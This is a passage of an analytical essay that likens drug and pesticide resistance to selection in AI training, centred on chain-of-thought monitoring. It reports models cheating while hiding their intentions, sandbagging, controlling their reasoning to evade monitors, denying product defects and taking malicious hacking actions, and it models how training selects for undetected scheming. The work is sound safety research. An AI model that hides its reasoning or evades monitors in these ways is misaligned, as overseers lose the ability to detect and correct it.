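The first results, in December 2025, were reassuring. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. OpenAI cautioned that it had studied only two runs and that much larger ones might have a different effect.

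### The warnings of 2025

Once a monitor can detect bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, an obvious next step is to penalise the model for them. Baker and colleagues tried this and found that training could remove the visible intentions without stopping the cheating. The penalty applied only to what the monitor could see, so if two attempts cheat equally well and the intention is visible in only one, the penalty makes the other more probable.

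This is the AI evidence that most closely resembles drug resistance. The finding that reasoning reveals cheating was correct at first, but it stopped being true because the researchers acted on it. The practical lesson was to keep the chain of thought out of the reward, and OpenAI has committed to applying no direct training pressure to the reasoning of its leading models.

Korbak and colleagues warned that this might not be enough. Developers also use monitors to find and fix flaws in their training tasks that let models cheat. Korbak and colleagues suggested that this could put "evolutionary pressure" on reasoning across several training runs, though they gave no evidence that it had. For example, developers might fix the flaws that models mention exploiting and never learn of those that models exploit without comment. The cheating that survives into later runs would then be mostly the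 kind that reasoning does not reveal, even though nobody had penalised any reasoning. OpenAI's worry about turning each detected failure into a new test has the same structure.

The paper also lists ways written reasoning could become less informative even if no monitor is used in training. A model uses many of the same parameters to write its reasoning and its answers, so training it to give answers that look good may change its reasoning too. Reasoning could also drift away from ordinary language when developers reward only correct results, and new architectures might let models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

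### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

In 2026 OpenAI built a system to scan its past training for breaches of its own rule. It found breaches in part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, where the graders (AI models that score each attempt) had access to the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored about 1.5% of the attempts.

When OpenAI looked for damage, it found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and that monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also retrained one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and saw no effect on its monitorability. In several further experiments, it deliberately put pressure on particular features of the reasoning, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but this did not change them substantially. All but one of these experiments used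 more affected samples than any released model had.

OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and revised it in response to criticism. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer says the evidence removed 80% of the concern the accident would have added about releasing these models. He still sees a roughly 3% chance that the models learned to stop mentioning something alarming, such as a goal of gaining power.

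An average score could easily miss a change like that. Suppose a model mentions such a goal in 0.1% of its attempts, and the grader penalises every mention it sees. If grading affected 1.5% of attempts, only 15 attempts in a million would be penalised for mentioning the goal. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) The model might learn to leave the goal out while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so its monitorability score would not change. Trials that measure a pesticide's average efficacy could likewise miss resistance when only 1% of the pest population is resistant.

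Whether so little pressure could have any effect depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps confidential for commercial reasons. The reviewer thinks even this tiny fraction was plausibly more training than almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines has used. But he expects that an affected model would still reveal a harmful plan when it acted on one. The main loss would be early evidence about its goals.

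Anthropic has made the same mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's earlier post on those errors, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided them. Outsiders evidently can't tell from a model's behaviour whether its developer followed the rule.

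The reviewer thinks other influences may matter more than the accident. One is spillover from training on answers. Another is that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text written by older ones, so uninformative reasoning could pass from one model to the next. This would be a form of inheritance, and the evolutionary pressure that Korbak and colleagues describe could act on it.

### Models that could not control their reasoning

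A model could also evade a monitor by controlling what it writes in its reasoning. In March 2026, models seemed far from able to do this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes tests of 13 models on problems that included an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noticed in their reasoning that they were failing, but still didn't comply. Telling them they were being monitored raised their success rate only slightly.

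More reinforcement learning made models worse at controlling their written reasoning. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the success rate fell more than tenfold during training on mathematics. OpenAI concluded that models' control over their reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but said that it did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

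Six months later, control was much higher in OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, OpenAI's test (750–1,250 tokens of reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
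| Length of mathematics problem it solves half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor of its reasoning caught, after instructions to avoid detection | nearly 100% | below 11% |

The first two rows give different figures for the same model because the tests differ. AISI warns that Astra's figure in the third row may be too high because some of the problems could have been in its training data.

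These rows measure abilities that could help a model avoid a monitor. OpenAI also tested monitorability without instructing the models to hide anything. A monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the test settings but remained in two others. In one of those two, which involves health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

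Monitors that saw both Astra's reasoning and its actions did better than monitors that saw only the reasoning, but they generally did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on its predecessor, though that improvement is partly an artefact. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures as instructed, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid the figures less skilfully.

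Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to evade them. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but didn't tell it to evade the monitor. Astra then wrote much less, and the monitor, which had previously caught all the successful attacks, missed some. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack. In a test of deliberately wrong answers, telling Astra about a monitor in a similar way made no difference.

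Astra apparently can't hide complicated reasoning. OpenAI gave it secret mathematics problems that it could solve only by writing out its work, and a monitor with access to everything noticed every time. The danger is therefore greatest for misbehaviour that takes little thought, such as deliberately underperforming on a test, where a wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI says it probably couldn't catch this reliably if Astra tried to conceal it.

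### Harder to monitor but better behaved

Astra also committed fewer safety violations. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test with very hard hacking problems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit a decoy system in 59.6% of cases and Astra never did.

The decoy result is better evidence than the deception flags because exploiting the decoy requires an action, which researchers can see whether or not the model explains itself. Flags for deception may depend more on the written reasoning, in which case a model that writes less could receive fewer flags without behaving better. Evaluation awareness also complicates the results, since Astra mentioned in 8.8% of the coding tasks that it might be in a test, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still took malicious actions against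 outside targets in 60 of 499 runs of AISI's simulated hacking challenges, though in only 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access.

OpenAI judged that the model's behaviour had improved enough to release it, and extended its monitoring of actions and reasoning to all use of Astra with tools. It also said that another fall of this kind would probably make it much less confident that it could detect many forms of misbehaviour.

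### What could have caused the fall

Direct training pressure on the reasoning would be the cause most like drug resistance. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that Astra's training included no significant pressure of this kind. The claim is more credible because OpenAI had by then built its system for finding accidental pressure, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

Some form of reinforcement learning was probably involved, because Astra's control over its reasoning rose especially during that stage. This reverses the pattern OpenAI reported in March, and OpenAI is still investigating why. All reinforcement learning is selection in a broad sense, but selection-driven decay also requires that developers' use of the monitor changed the models, which a rise in control during training on coding or mathematics does not show.

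Greater capability alone may explain much of the change. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything has less need to reason in writing, which weakens the first of Korbak and colleagues' two reasons for trusting the text. OpenAI found that the increase in control correlated with the increase in what models can do without written reasoning. GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model from the same generation as Astra, followed instructions about its reasoning in 23.2% of cases, compared with 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI's use of monitors across training runs were the main cause, we might expect the two GPT-6 models to have changed by similar amounts. This evidence is only suggestive, because their training may have differed in other ways.

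The effect of architecture is harder to assess. The day before Astra's release, *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) pointed to a report in The Information that OpenAI was using a new technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. Forkast, a trade publication, calls the technique "recurrent depth" and blames it for Astra's less legible reasoning. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain the rise in control over reasoning. But that statement does not cover Astra's ability to work without written reasoning, which could also reduce monitorability.

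OpenAI's researchers returned to the question in November with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). They found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve models' ability to reason without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase models' control over their reasoning. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. According to Inc. Russia's summary, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some of the tests.

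Other researchers have reported further causes in smaller experiments. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes some of the loss to rewards that fail to measure what the developer wants. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of AISI, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat at coding. The written reasoning stopped matching what the model did in the run that used a common penalty for keeping a model close to its starting version, but it still matched in the run without the penalty. Two runs are too few to establish that the penalty was responsible.

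The problem may affect more than one model. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its pre-release tests of models.

None of this rules out evolutionary pressure. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its large training runs before Astra, so the conditions for it existed. To show that it had an effect, someone would have to compare models from two similar series of training runs, where developers used a monitor to fix flaws in only one. OpenAI has reported no such comparison for Astra.

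### Shorter reasoning without a monitor

Reasoning costs money, so developers have an incentive to shorten it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested how shortening reasoning affects monitorability. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to answer science questions correctly with less reasoning. Another AI model then rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for completeness and for clarity, and the monitorability score was the geometric mean of the two ratings.

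| Test questions | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Mathematics (AIME) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

Monitorability fell on all three sets of questions, although no monitor took part in the training and the model had nothing to hide. The training rewarded text sufficient for a right answer, and some of what it removed would have helped a reader. The decline was modest, about 8% on the science questions. The experiment did not test whether monitors missed more misbehaviour, so it shows only that the reasoning became less complete or less clear. But most of Astra's lower score also came from shorter reasoning, so the experiment makes it more plausible that the lower score can be explained without a monitor.

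### Training the information back in

Anwar and colleagues then tried to restore what training had removed. Their method rewards reasoning that helps to predict the answer. The model attempts the same problem several times. For each attempt, the reward is

ln(probability of the answer after its own reasoning / average probability of that answer after the reasoning from every attempt)

divided by the length of the answer. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from three other attempts. The average is 0.3, and ln(0.8/0.3) is 0.98. If the reasoning were so vague that the answer was equally probable after all four, the logarithm would be zero. The method concentrates on the least informative reasoning and uses no monitor, so the training does not teach the model to satisfy or avoid a particular one. A second term limits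 changes in which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, to discourage the model from giving its words private meanings.

For the model with shortened reasoning, this recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered only 24% on the mathematics questions.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, was a harder case. The researchers had deliberately trained it to cheat on coding tests and hide the cheating from a monitor. The table gives the results before and after the repair, with and without the second term.

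| | Cheated | Solved the problem properly | Recall on cheating | False alarms on other attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Without the second term | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The monitor's recall rose from 1.4% to 37.4% with few extra false alarms, but it still missed nearly two-thirds of the cheating. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated much less. If recall had stayed at 1.4%, it would still have fallen to 26%. Training mainly made the model more likely to choose reasoning that led to honest solutions, which it could already produce.

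A false alarm rate of 3.9% is low for a model that cheats in a quarter of its attempts. But if a model cheated once in a thousand attempts, a monitor with the same recall and false alarm rate would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case it caught.

In a third experiment, GPT-OSS-120B played a customer-support agent. Training on invented documents, including some about monitoring, had taught it to deny product defects and to make its reasoning less revealing. The documents contained no examples of such reasoning, and no reward was applied to the chain of thought. Before the repair, the model denied the defect in 56% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 40% of those denials. After the repair, the model denied it in 25%, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials.

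Anwar and colleagues caution that they degraded all three models on purpose, and that the method may not work on failures that arise on their own in more capable systems. They also can't guarantee that a model trained this way can no longer conceal its reasoning when it has an incentive to. Chloroquine regained its effect in Malawi after doctors stopped prescribing it, whereas these models recovered under training designed to restore what they had lost. Anwar and colleagues leave to future work whether the recovery would survive further training for other purposes or renewed pressure from a monitor.

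## What the cases share: the arithmetic of selection in drugs and in training

A weed population under herbicide and an AI model in training both contain variants that become more or less common at different rates. The formula for the odds of resistance also applies exactly to a model's behaviours under some training methods. Under more common methods, rare behaviours usually spread far more slowly than resistant weeds.

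### The shared equation

Biologists often describe selection with the replicator equation. For a variant that makes up a share x of the population,

rate of change of x = x × (the variant's fitness − average fitness)

Fitness here means a growth rate. When we compare two variants, the average fitness cancels out, so the logarithm of their odds changes at a constant rate equal to the difference between their fitnesses. This is the continuous-time version of the earlier formula for resistance, in which the odds multiply by the same factor, w, in each generation.

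A model in training has probabilities where a population has shares. An algorithm called multiplicative weights updates them by the rule

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(learning rate × reward)

and then rescales them to add up to one. The learning rate sets the size of each step. The odds of behaviour A against behaviour B therefore multiply at every step by

w = e^(learning rate × (reward of A − reward of B))

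With a learning rate of 1, a behaviour whose reward is 0.69 higher than the alternative's has a w of 2. If it starts at one attempt in a million, it makes up half of all attempts after 20 steps, just as resistance did in the first worked example. The model carries its old probabilities into the next step, which is enough to satisfy Lewontin's condition on inheritance even though nothing reproduces.

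*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) explains that multiplicative weights and the discrete-time replicator equation are the same algorithm for a single repeated decision where the reward of every option is known. The link extends to policy gradient methods, which adjust a model's parameters to raise its expected reward. A natural policy gradient also corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the model's behaviour. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) shows that this corrected method follows the multiplicative-weights rule if the model has a separate adjustable score for every option.

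### Why rare behaviours usually spread slowly

Without the correction, the arithmetic changes. A model typically gives each option a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. An ordinary policy gradient then changes each score by

learning rate × the option's probability × (its reward − average reward)

The replicator version lacks the middle factor. With that factor, the score of an option with a probability of 1% changes at only a hundredth of the replicator speed, however high its reward.

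With two options, the log odds of the better option change at 2p(1 − p) times the replicator speed, where p is its probability. The table shows how long the better option takes to reach 50% when the reward difference would double its odds at every step under multiplicative weights.

| Starting probability | Steps under multiplicative weights | Steps under an ordinary softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
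| 1 in 100 | 7 | about 80 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | about 730 |
| 1 in a million | 20 | about 720,000 |

With more than two options, the best one can even become less likely at first. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three actions that earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the best action starts at a probability of 5% and the second best at 1%, training gets close to the best result within 100 steps. If the best starts at 1% and the second best at 5%, training first moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to get away from it. Cen and Chi cite harder problems with many successive decisions, where the time needed grows exponentially or faster.

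These calculations assume that the training method has access to the reward for every option. In practice, a model learns only from what it tries. Suppose a small training run has 500 steps, each with eight attempts at 32 prompts, for a total of 128,000 attempts. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million per attempt has only a 12% chance of appearing at least once. If it never appears, it receives no reward, even if that reward would have been high.

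A replicator-style method could give rare behaviours more weight when they appear, to compensate for their rarity. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics with Capped Implicit Exploration* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this makes the updates noisier, whereas in the ordinary method the extra weight cancels out.

GRPO, a common method for training language models, scores several attempts at the same prompt against each other. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the spread. *Co-RL* (2026) notes in its derivation that the update is zero if all the attempts earn the same reward. But if one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about 2.6 and the others about −0.4 each. A rare behaviour that earns a reward can therefore be strongly reinforced as soon as it appears, though whether it appears is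 a matter of chance, like the establishment of a new mutation.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares GRPO to natural selection and derives an equation for how the shares of good and bad answers change. The share of bad answers, p, changes in proportion to the square of p(1 − p), rather than to p(1 − p) as in the replicator equation, so it changes more slowly. Dividing by the spread of rewards offsets part of this slowdown.

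A common behaviour also has an advantage over a rare one that gets the same reward. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) point out in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* that GRPO gives familiar forms of a correct solution credit in proportion to how often the model produces them, and gives rare forms little. They improved a model's results on competition mathematics by shifting credit towards the rare forms. The same change might help a rare form of cheating spread if the grader marked it as correct.

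### Selection in a real language model

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) made selection easy to see by training a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answered correctly when the question was labeled A and refused when it was labeled B. Bob did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical, and at first the model chose each character about half the time.

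They then applied reinforcement learning only to questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the names. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. It still had the knowledge to answer those questions, but training had selected a character that refused to. A 27-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

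In another version, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled each question with a year and trained a model on three characters, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. At first the model mostly used the 2024 character. It used the 2025 character 81% of the time after reinforcement learning on 2025 questions, and the 2026 character 96% of the time after further training on 2026 questions. Each round of training fixed the latest failure, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

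The 2025 round also gives a rough check on the mathematics. The 2025 and 2026 characters answer 2025 questions equally well, so under the replicator equation their ratio should have stayed at about 3 to 1. It rose to at least 4 to 1. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two characters are equally rewarded, an ordinary gradient increases the share of the more common one. The check is weak because the starting ratio comes from the data used to build the model, not from a measurement of the model itself.

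Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built these failures into the models and don't expect natural ones to look much like them. The experiments show that reinforcement learning can select among behaviors a model already has, but not how often ordinary models have such alternatives.

### Honest work, visible cheating and unseen cheating

In an invented example, a model works honestly in 80% of its runs and cheats in 20%. A monitor detects the cheating in 19% of runs and misses it in 1%, so its recall is 95%. The developer penalises all detected cheating. Each training step multiplies the probability of honest work by 1, detected cheating by 0.8 and undetected cheating by 1.1, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

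| Steps | Honest | Visible cheating | Unseen cheating | Total cheating | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 20% | 95% |
| 5 | 91.1% | 7.1% | 1.8% | 8.9% | 79% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 2.4% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 44% |
| 20 | 92.0% | 0.25% | 7.7% | 8.0% | 3% |
| 32 | 79.1% | 0.01% | 20.9% | 20.9% | below 0.1% |

Training reduces total cheating to 5.3% over the first 12 steps. Cheating then rises, passing its original level at step 32. A developer who looked only at the monitor would see cheating fall from 19% to 0.25% by step 20, a 75-fold improvement. The true improvement at that step was 2.5-fold and already shrinking.

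Suppose that honest work earns more reward, which raises its weight from 1 to 1.2, and nothing else changes. Unseen cheating then falls from 1% to 0.5% after ten steps and 0.2% after 20. Recall still falls to 44% and then 3%, as before, because it depends only on the ratio between the two kinds of cheating. After 20 steps, the monitor misses 97% of the cheating in both versions, but the model cheats in 8% of runs in the first and about 0.2% in the second. A developer could move training towards the safer version by changing tasks so that cheating no longer earns reward.

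With the original weights and the same rewards, an ordinary softmax policy gradient gives a very different result. After 20 steps, visible cheating has fallen to about 8% and unseen cheating to about 0.7%, so recall is still 92%. Unseen cheating earns the highest reward, but honest work also earns more than average at first, and its high probability gives it a much larger update. Unseen cheating would take over only after several thousand steps. Neither version predicts the speed of real training, because behaviours in a neural network share parameters, so a change in one can affect the others.

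The example separates two conditions:

- the monitor loses recall if unseen cheating has a higher weight than visible cheating
- unseen cheating becomes more common in the long run if it has a higher weight than honest work

Both also require the model to at least occasionally try cheating that the monitor misses. The loss of recall is selection-driven decay only if the difference in weight comes from people acting on what the monitor found. If visible cheating were becoming rarer because it worked less well, recall would fall even if nobody read the monitor's reports.

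The same conditions apply to a test score, except that the competition is between whole ways of behaving, such as behaving well everywhere and behaving well only in situations that resemble the test. Training on the test alone rewards both equally. Good behaviour in tests doesn't compete with bad behaviour elsewhere, because the same model can do both.

### The conditions in the six cases

The table applies this to the six cases. Bt crops and glyphosate have separate rows, as do the two results on chain-of-thought monitoring.

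| Case | What selection favoured | What people did | Measure that lost validity | Speed | Reversal | Evidence for selection as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonorrhoea | Resistant strains | Prescribed antibiotics | Cure rates from earlier trials | Nine years for sulfonamides, decades for penicillin | Little sign of it for penicillin | Strong: known resistance genes and old stored isolates |
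| Soybean rust | Fungi less sensitive to fungicides | Sprayed crops | Average control in past trials | Tebuconazole fell from 78% to 18% in nine years | Not clearly shown | Strong, though its exact share of the decline is unknown |
| Bt crops | Insects that survive the toxin | Planted Bt crops, often with small refuges | Early results on pest control | 5.2 years on average to the first evidence, where practical resistance developed | Partial in China | Strong: outcomes differed with dose and refuge |
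| Glyphosate | Resistant weeds | Sprayed repeatedly with little other weed control | The clean record before 1996 | 22 years to the first resistant species | Not shown | Strong: extra gene copies in resistant weeds |
| Malaria (chloroquine) | Resistant parasites | Prescribed and sold the drug | Its cure rate | Decades | Yes in Malawi, but not in many other places | Strong: resistance fell in Malawi but not in Zambia |
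| Blackmail and covert-action tests | Good conduct in test-like situations | Trained on such situations | Test score as a guide to other situations | One round of training | Not tested | Moderate for blackmail, weak for covert actions |
| Chain of thought: penalty experiment | Cheating without visible intentions | Penalised visible intentions | What the reasoning revealed about cheating | One training run | Not tested in the same model | Strong within the experiment |
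| Chain of thought: GPT-6 Astra | Unclear | Trained a more capable model | Monitorability | One model to the next | Unknown | Weak: capability and shorter reasoning are rival causes |

Bed nets don't fit the table well, because they went on protecting their users even though insecticide had selected for resistant mosquitoes.

The covert-action study is the least likely of these cases to show decay caused by selection. Scores improved even on evaluations unlike the training situations, and the models' awareness of being tested grew even without safety training.

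### A simulation of deceptive beliefs

Selection can also act between models, because developers tend to build new models from those that tested well. Eicher (2026) simulated this process in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value (how good or bad it is for the world) and a signal (how good it looks on an alignment test). Harmful beliefs that look good count as deceptive. Models with better test scores leave more copies, and the true value of their beliefs has no direct effect on how many they leave.

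The outcome depends mainly on ρ, the correlation between signal and value. In the simplest version, deceptive beliefs made up an average of 35% of the final population when ρ was zero, and none when ρ was 1. Before any selection, the expected share is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

or 25% when ρ is zero. Half of the beliefs that look good are then harmful, so selecting only for looks would push the share towards 50%. The rise to 35% therefore follows more or less directly from the assumptions. Even a good test leaves some deceptive beliefs for selection to act on, since the formula gives about 10% when ρ is 0.8.

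Stronger selection made little difference in this version. The final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21% at every selection strength Eicher tried. Eicher attributes the results without mutation largely to starting conditions and drift (random changes in which models leave copies), so they are poor evidence about selection.

A later version drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. With 10% of beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population. The true increase was probably smaller, because the neutral cluster was centred close to zero and some of its beliefs would also have counted as deceptive from the start. When Eicher added mutation, stronger selection raised test scores a lot and lowered average true value from −0.058 to −0.083, a small change given that the benign and deceptive clusters were centred at 0.7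 and −0.7.

Eicher also tried several remedies. On its own, updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value. Gradually improving the correlation between signal and value cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell. Combining both with mutation cut the share by 8.7 points and left test scores unchanged. Eicher claims in the conclusion that test scores also improved significantly, but the results don't show this. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

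The differences are statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance variation between simulation runs. That doesn't show that real models resemble the simulated ones, because real beliefs interact, while the simulated ones have fixed values that are added together. The simulation does show that developers can select for deception without training any model to deceive, if the test rewards some harmful beliefs and developers keep building on the highest scorers.

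### When to train against a scheming monitor

A developer whose monitor catches a model scheming has to decide whether to penalise the scheming in training. Suppose, as a simplification, that a training run has a 50% chance of producing an aligned model, a 45% chance of producing a weak schemer that the monitor catches, and a 5% chance of producing a strong schemer that the monitor misses.

If training against the monitor eliminates weak schemers and does nothing else, the probabilities become 91% for an aligned model and 9% for a strong schemer. An aligned model is now much more likely, but so is a strong schemer. Training may also generalise, so that it favours aligned models over strong schemers. Let R be the factor by which it raises the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. Strong schemers become no more likely than before only if

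R ≥ 1 + probability of a weak schemer / probability of an aligned model

In this example, R must be at least 1.9. If the probability of a weak schemer were only 5% and that of an aligned model 90%, an R of 1.06 would be enough. The more often the monitor catches scheming across separate training runs, the better the training has to generalise. This is counterintuitive, because more examples of misconduct might seem to make training more effective.

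The three-behaviour example has the same structure, with honest work in place of aligned models and unseen cheating in place of strong schemers. Its threshold is 1.24. With the original weights, R is 0.15 after 20 steps, because unseen cheating gains on honest work at every step. When honest work has a weight of 1.2, R is 5.7 and unseen cheating declines.

R is hard to estimate because the monitor, by definition, misses strong schemers, so the developer can't count them before and after training. The developer could train against some monitors and test with others that work differently, but would still miss any schemers that evade all of them. The penalty experiment on chains of thought suggests that R can be below 1, since cheating continued after its visible signs had gone. Anthropic's training on ethical advice is more encouraging because it improved results on a held-out assessment, but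 that assessment did not measure R either.

The comparison also depends on what the developer would do instead. If it discarded every model the monitor caught and retrained from scratch, it would also end up with a strong schemer 9% of the time. The probability stays at 5% only if the developer gives up after catching a weak schemer. Unlike penalising the scheming, starting again does not teach the caught model how to avoid the monitor. But it requires another training run, and the developer may need several if most runs produce weak schemers.

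## Where training differs from treatment

A farmer who sprays a field can't choose which weeds survive or bring back last year's weeds if the spraying goes wrong, but an AI developer can come close to choosing which behaviors survive training and to restoring the model as it was before. Some differences between training and treatment make safety findings hold for longer than efficacy data for drugs and pesticides. Others make the findings go out of date sooner or cause them to be wrong from the start.

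### Choosing what training rewards

Doctors prescribe antibiotics to cure patients, and selection for resistance is a side effect that they can reduce but can't redirect. Developers, by contrast, decide what training rewards. In the earlier example with three behaviours, raising the reward for honest work was enough to make unseen cheating decline. Developers can also stop penalising whatever the monitor flags, which immediately ends the selection pressure from those penalties.

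Susceptible malaria parasites came back in Malawi after the drug pressure ended, but a model that a penalty has taught to leave its intentions out of its reasoning may go on doing so after the penalty ends, unless later training favours openness. The developer can return to a copy saved before the penalty and train it differently, but must then repeat the later training. Researchers can thaw gonorrhoea from the 1930s to test it, but health ministries cannot use it to replace the strains now in circulation.

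The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks this control makes natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the more pessimistic Eliezer Yudkowsky, he suggests animal breeding instead. If people were bred to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction), he thinks they would quite likely have both traits across the range of behaviour humans show today. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly break down only far beyond current human abilities. He doesn't argue for this in detail, or for most of his other disagreements with Yudkowsky. Others have pointed to dogs, since most breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted.

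One reply is that breeding controls only the traits that somebody checks. Tigers' prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection for hiding from prey left tigers bright orange and conspicuous to humans. Breeders selected pugs for flat faces and also gave them breathing problems. Training may similarly produce models that look right on everything developers measure but differ in other ways from what the developers wanted.

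Many models could pass a given test, but training is more likely to produce some than others, because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that fit their data. Developers can also supply billions of examples, far more than the few litters a breeder has to choose from. But the simplest pattern that fits the data may not be the one the developer intended.

The breeding argument is strongest for traits that developers can measure directly, such as whether code does what the user asked, and weaker for a model's intentions. Anthropic's blackmail experiments illustrate both points, since only the training on ethical advice improved the held-out assessment as well as the test score. Developers also don't always know what they are selecting for, as OpenAI and Anthropic discovered when they accidentally exposed chains of thought to their graders. Control over the reward can therefore make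 a safety finding last longer than an efficacy result if the developer knows what the reward favours.

### Directed and undirected change

Mutation is undirected, whereas training follows a gradient, which shows how to change a model's parameters to raise the reward fastest. In a model with a billion parameters, a random step moves on average about one 40,000th as far along the gradient as a gradient step of the same length, and it is as likely to move backwards as forwards. Microbes make up for this with numbers, because billions of them can carry different mutations at the same time.

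Directed change helps a developer who knows what good behaviour looks like. Anthropic's researchers could write examples of careful ethical reasoning and train the model on them, rather than wait for it to produce such reasoning by luck. Directed change can also make a detector fail faster, and how much faster depends on how the detector is used in training.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a monitor returns only a score, so training can't reinforce a way of cheating that the monitor misses until the model happens to try it. But some detectors are probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. A developer who trains against a probe can calculate the gradient through it, which gives the change in internal activity that lowers the probe's score fastest. Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic have no equivalent of this gradient.

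Some researchers therefore distinguish between two ways of training against a probe. If the developer keeps one probe fixed, a new probe trained afterwards may still detect what the old one now misses. If the developer retrains the probe every hundred steps or so, the model may develop internal activity that is hard for any probe to read.

Directed change speeds up both repair and decay, but does not in itself make findings more or less durable. A finding can go out of date within one training run, whereas resistance to a drug usually takes years to develop.

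### Discarding failures instead of training on them

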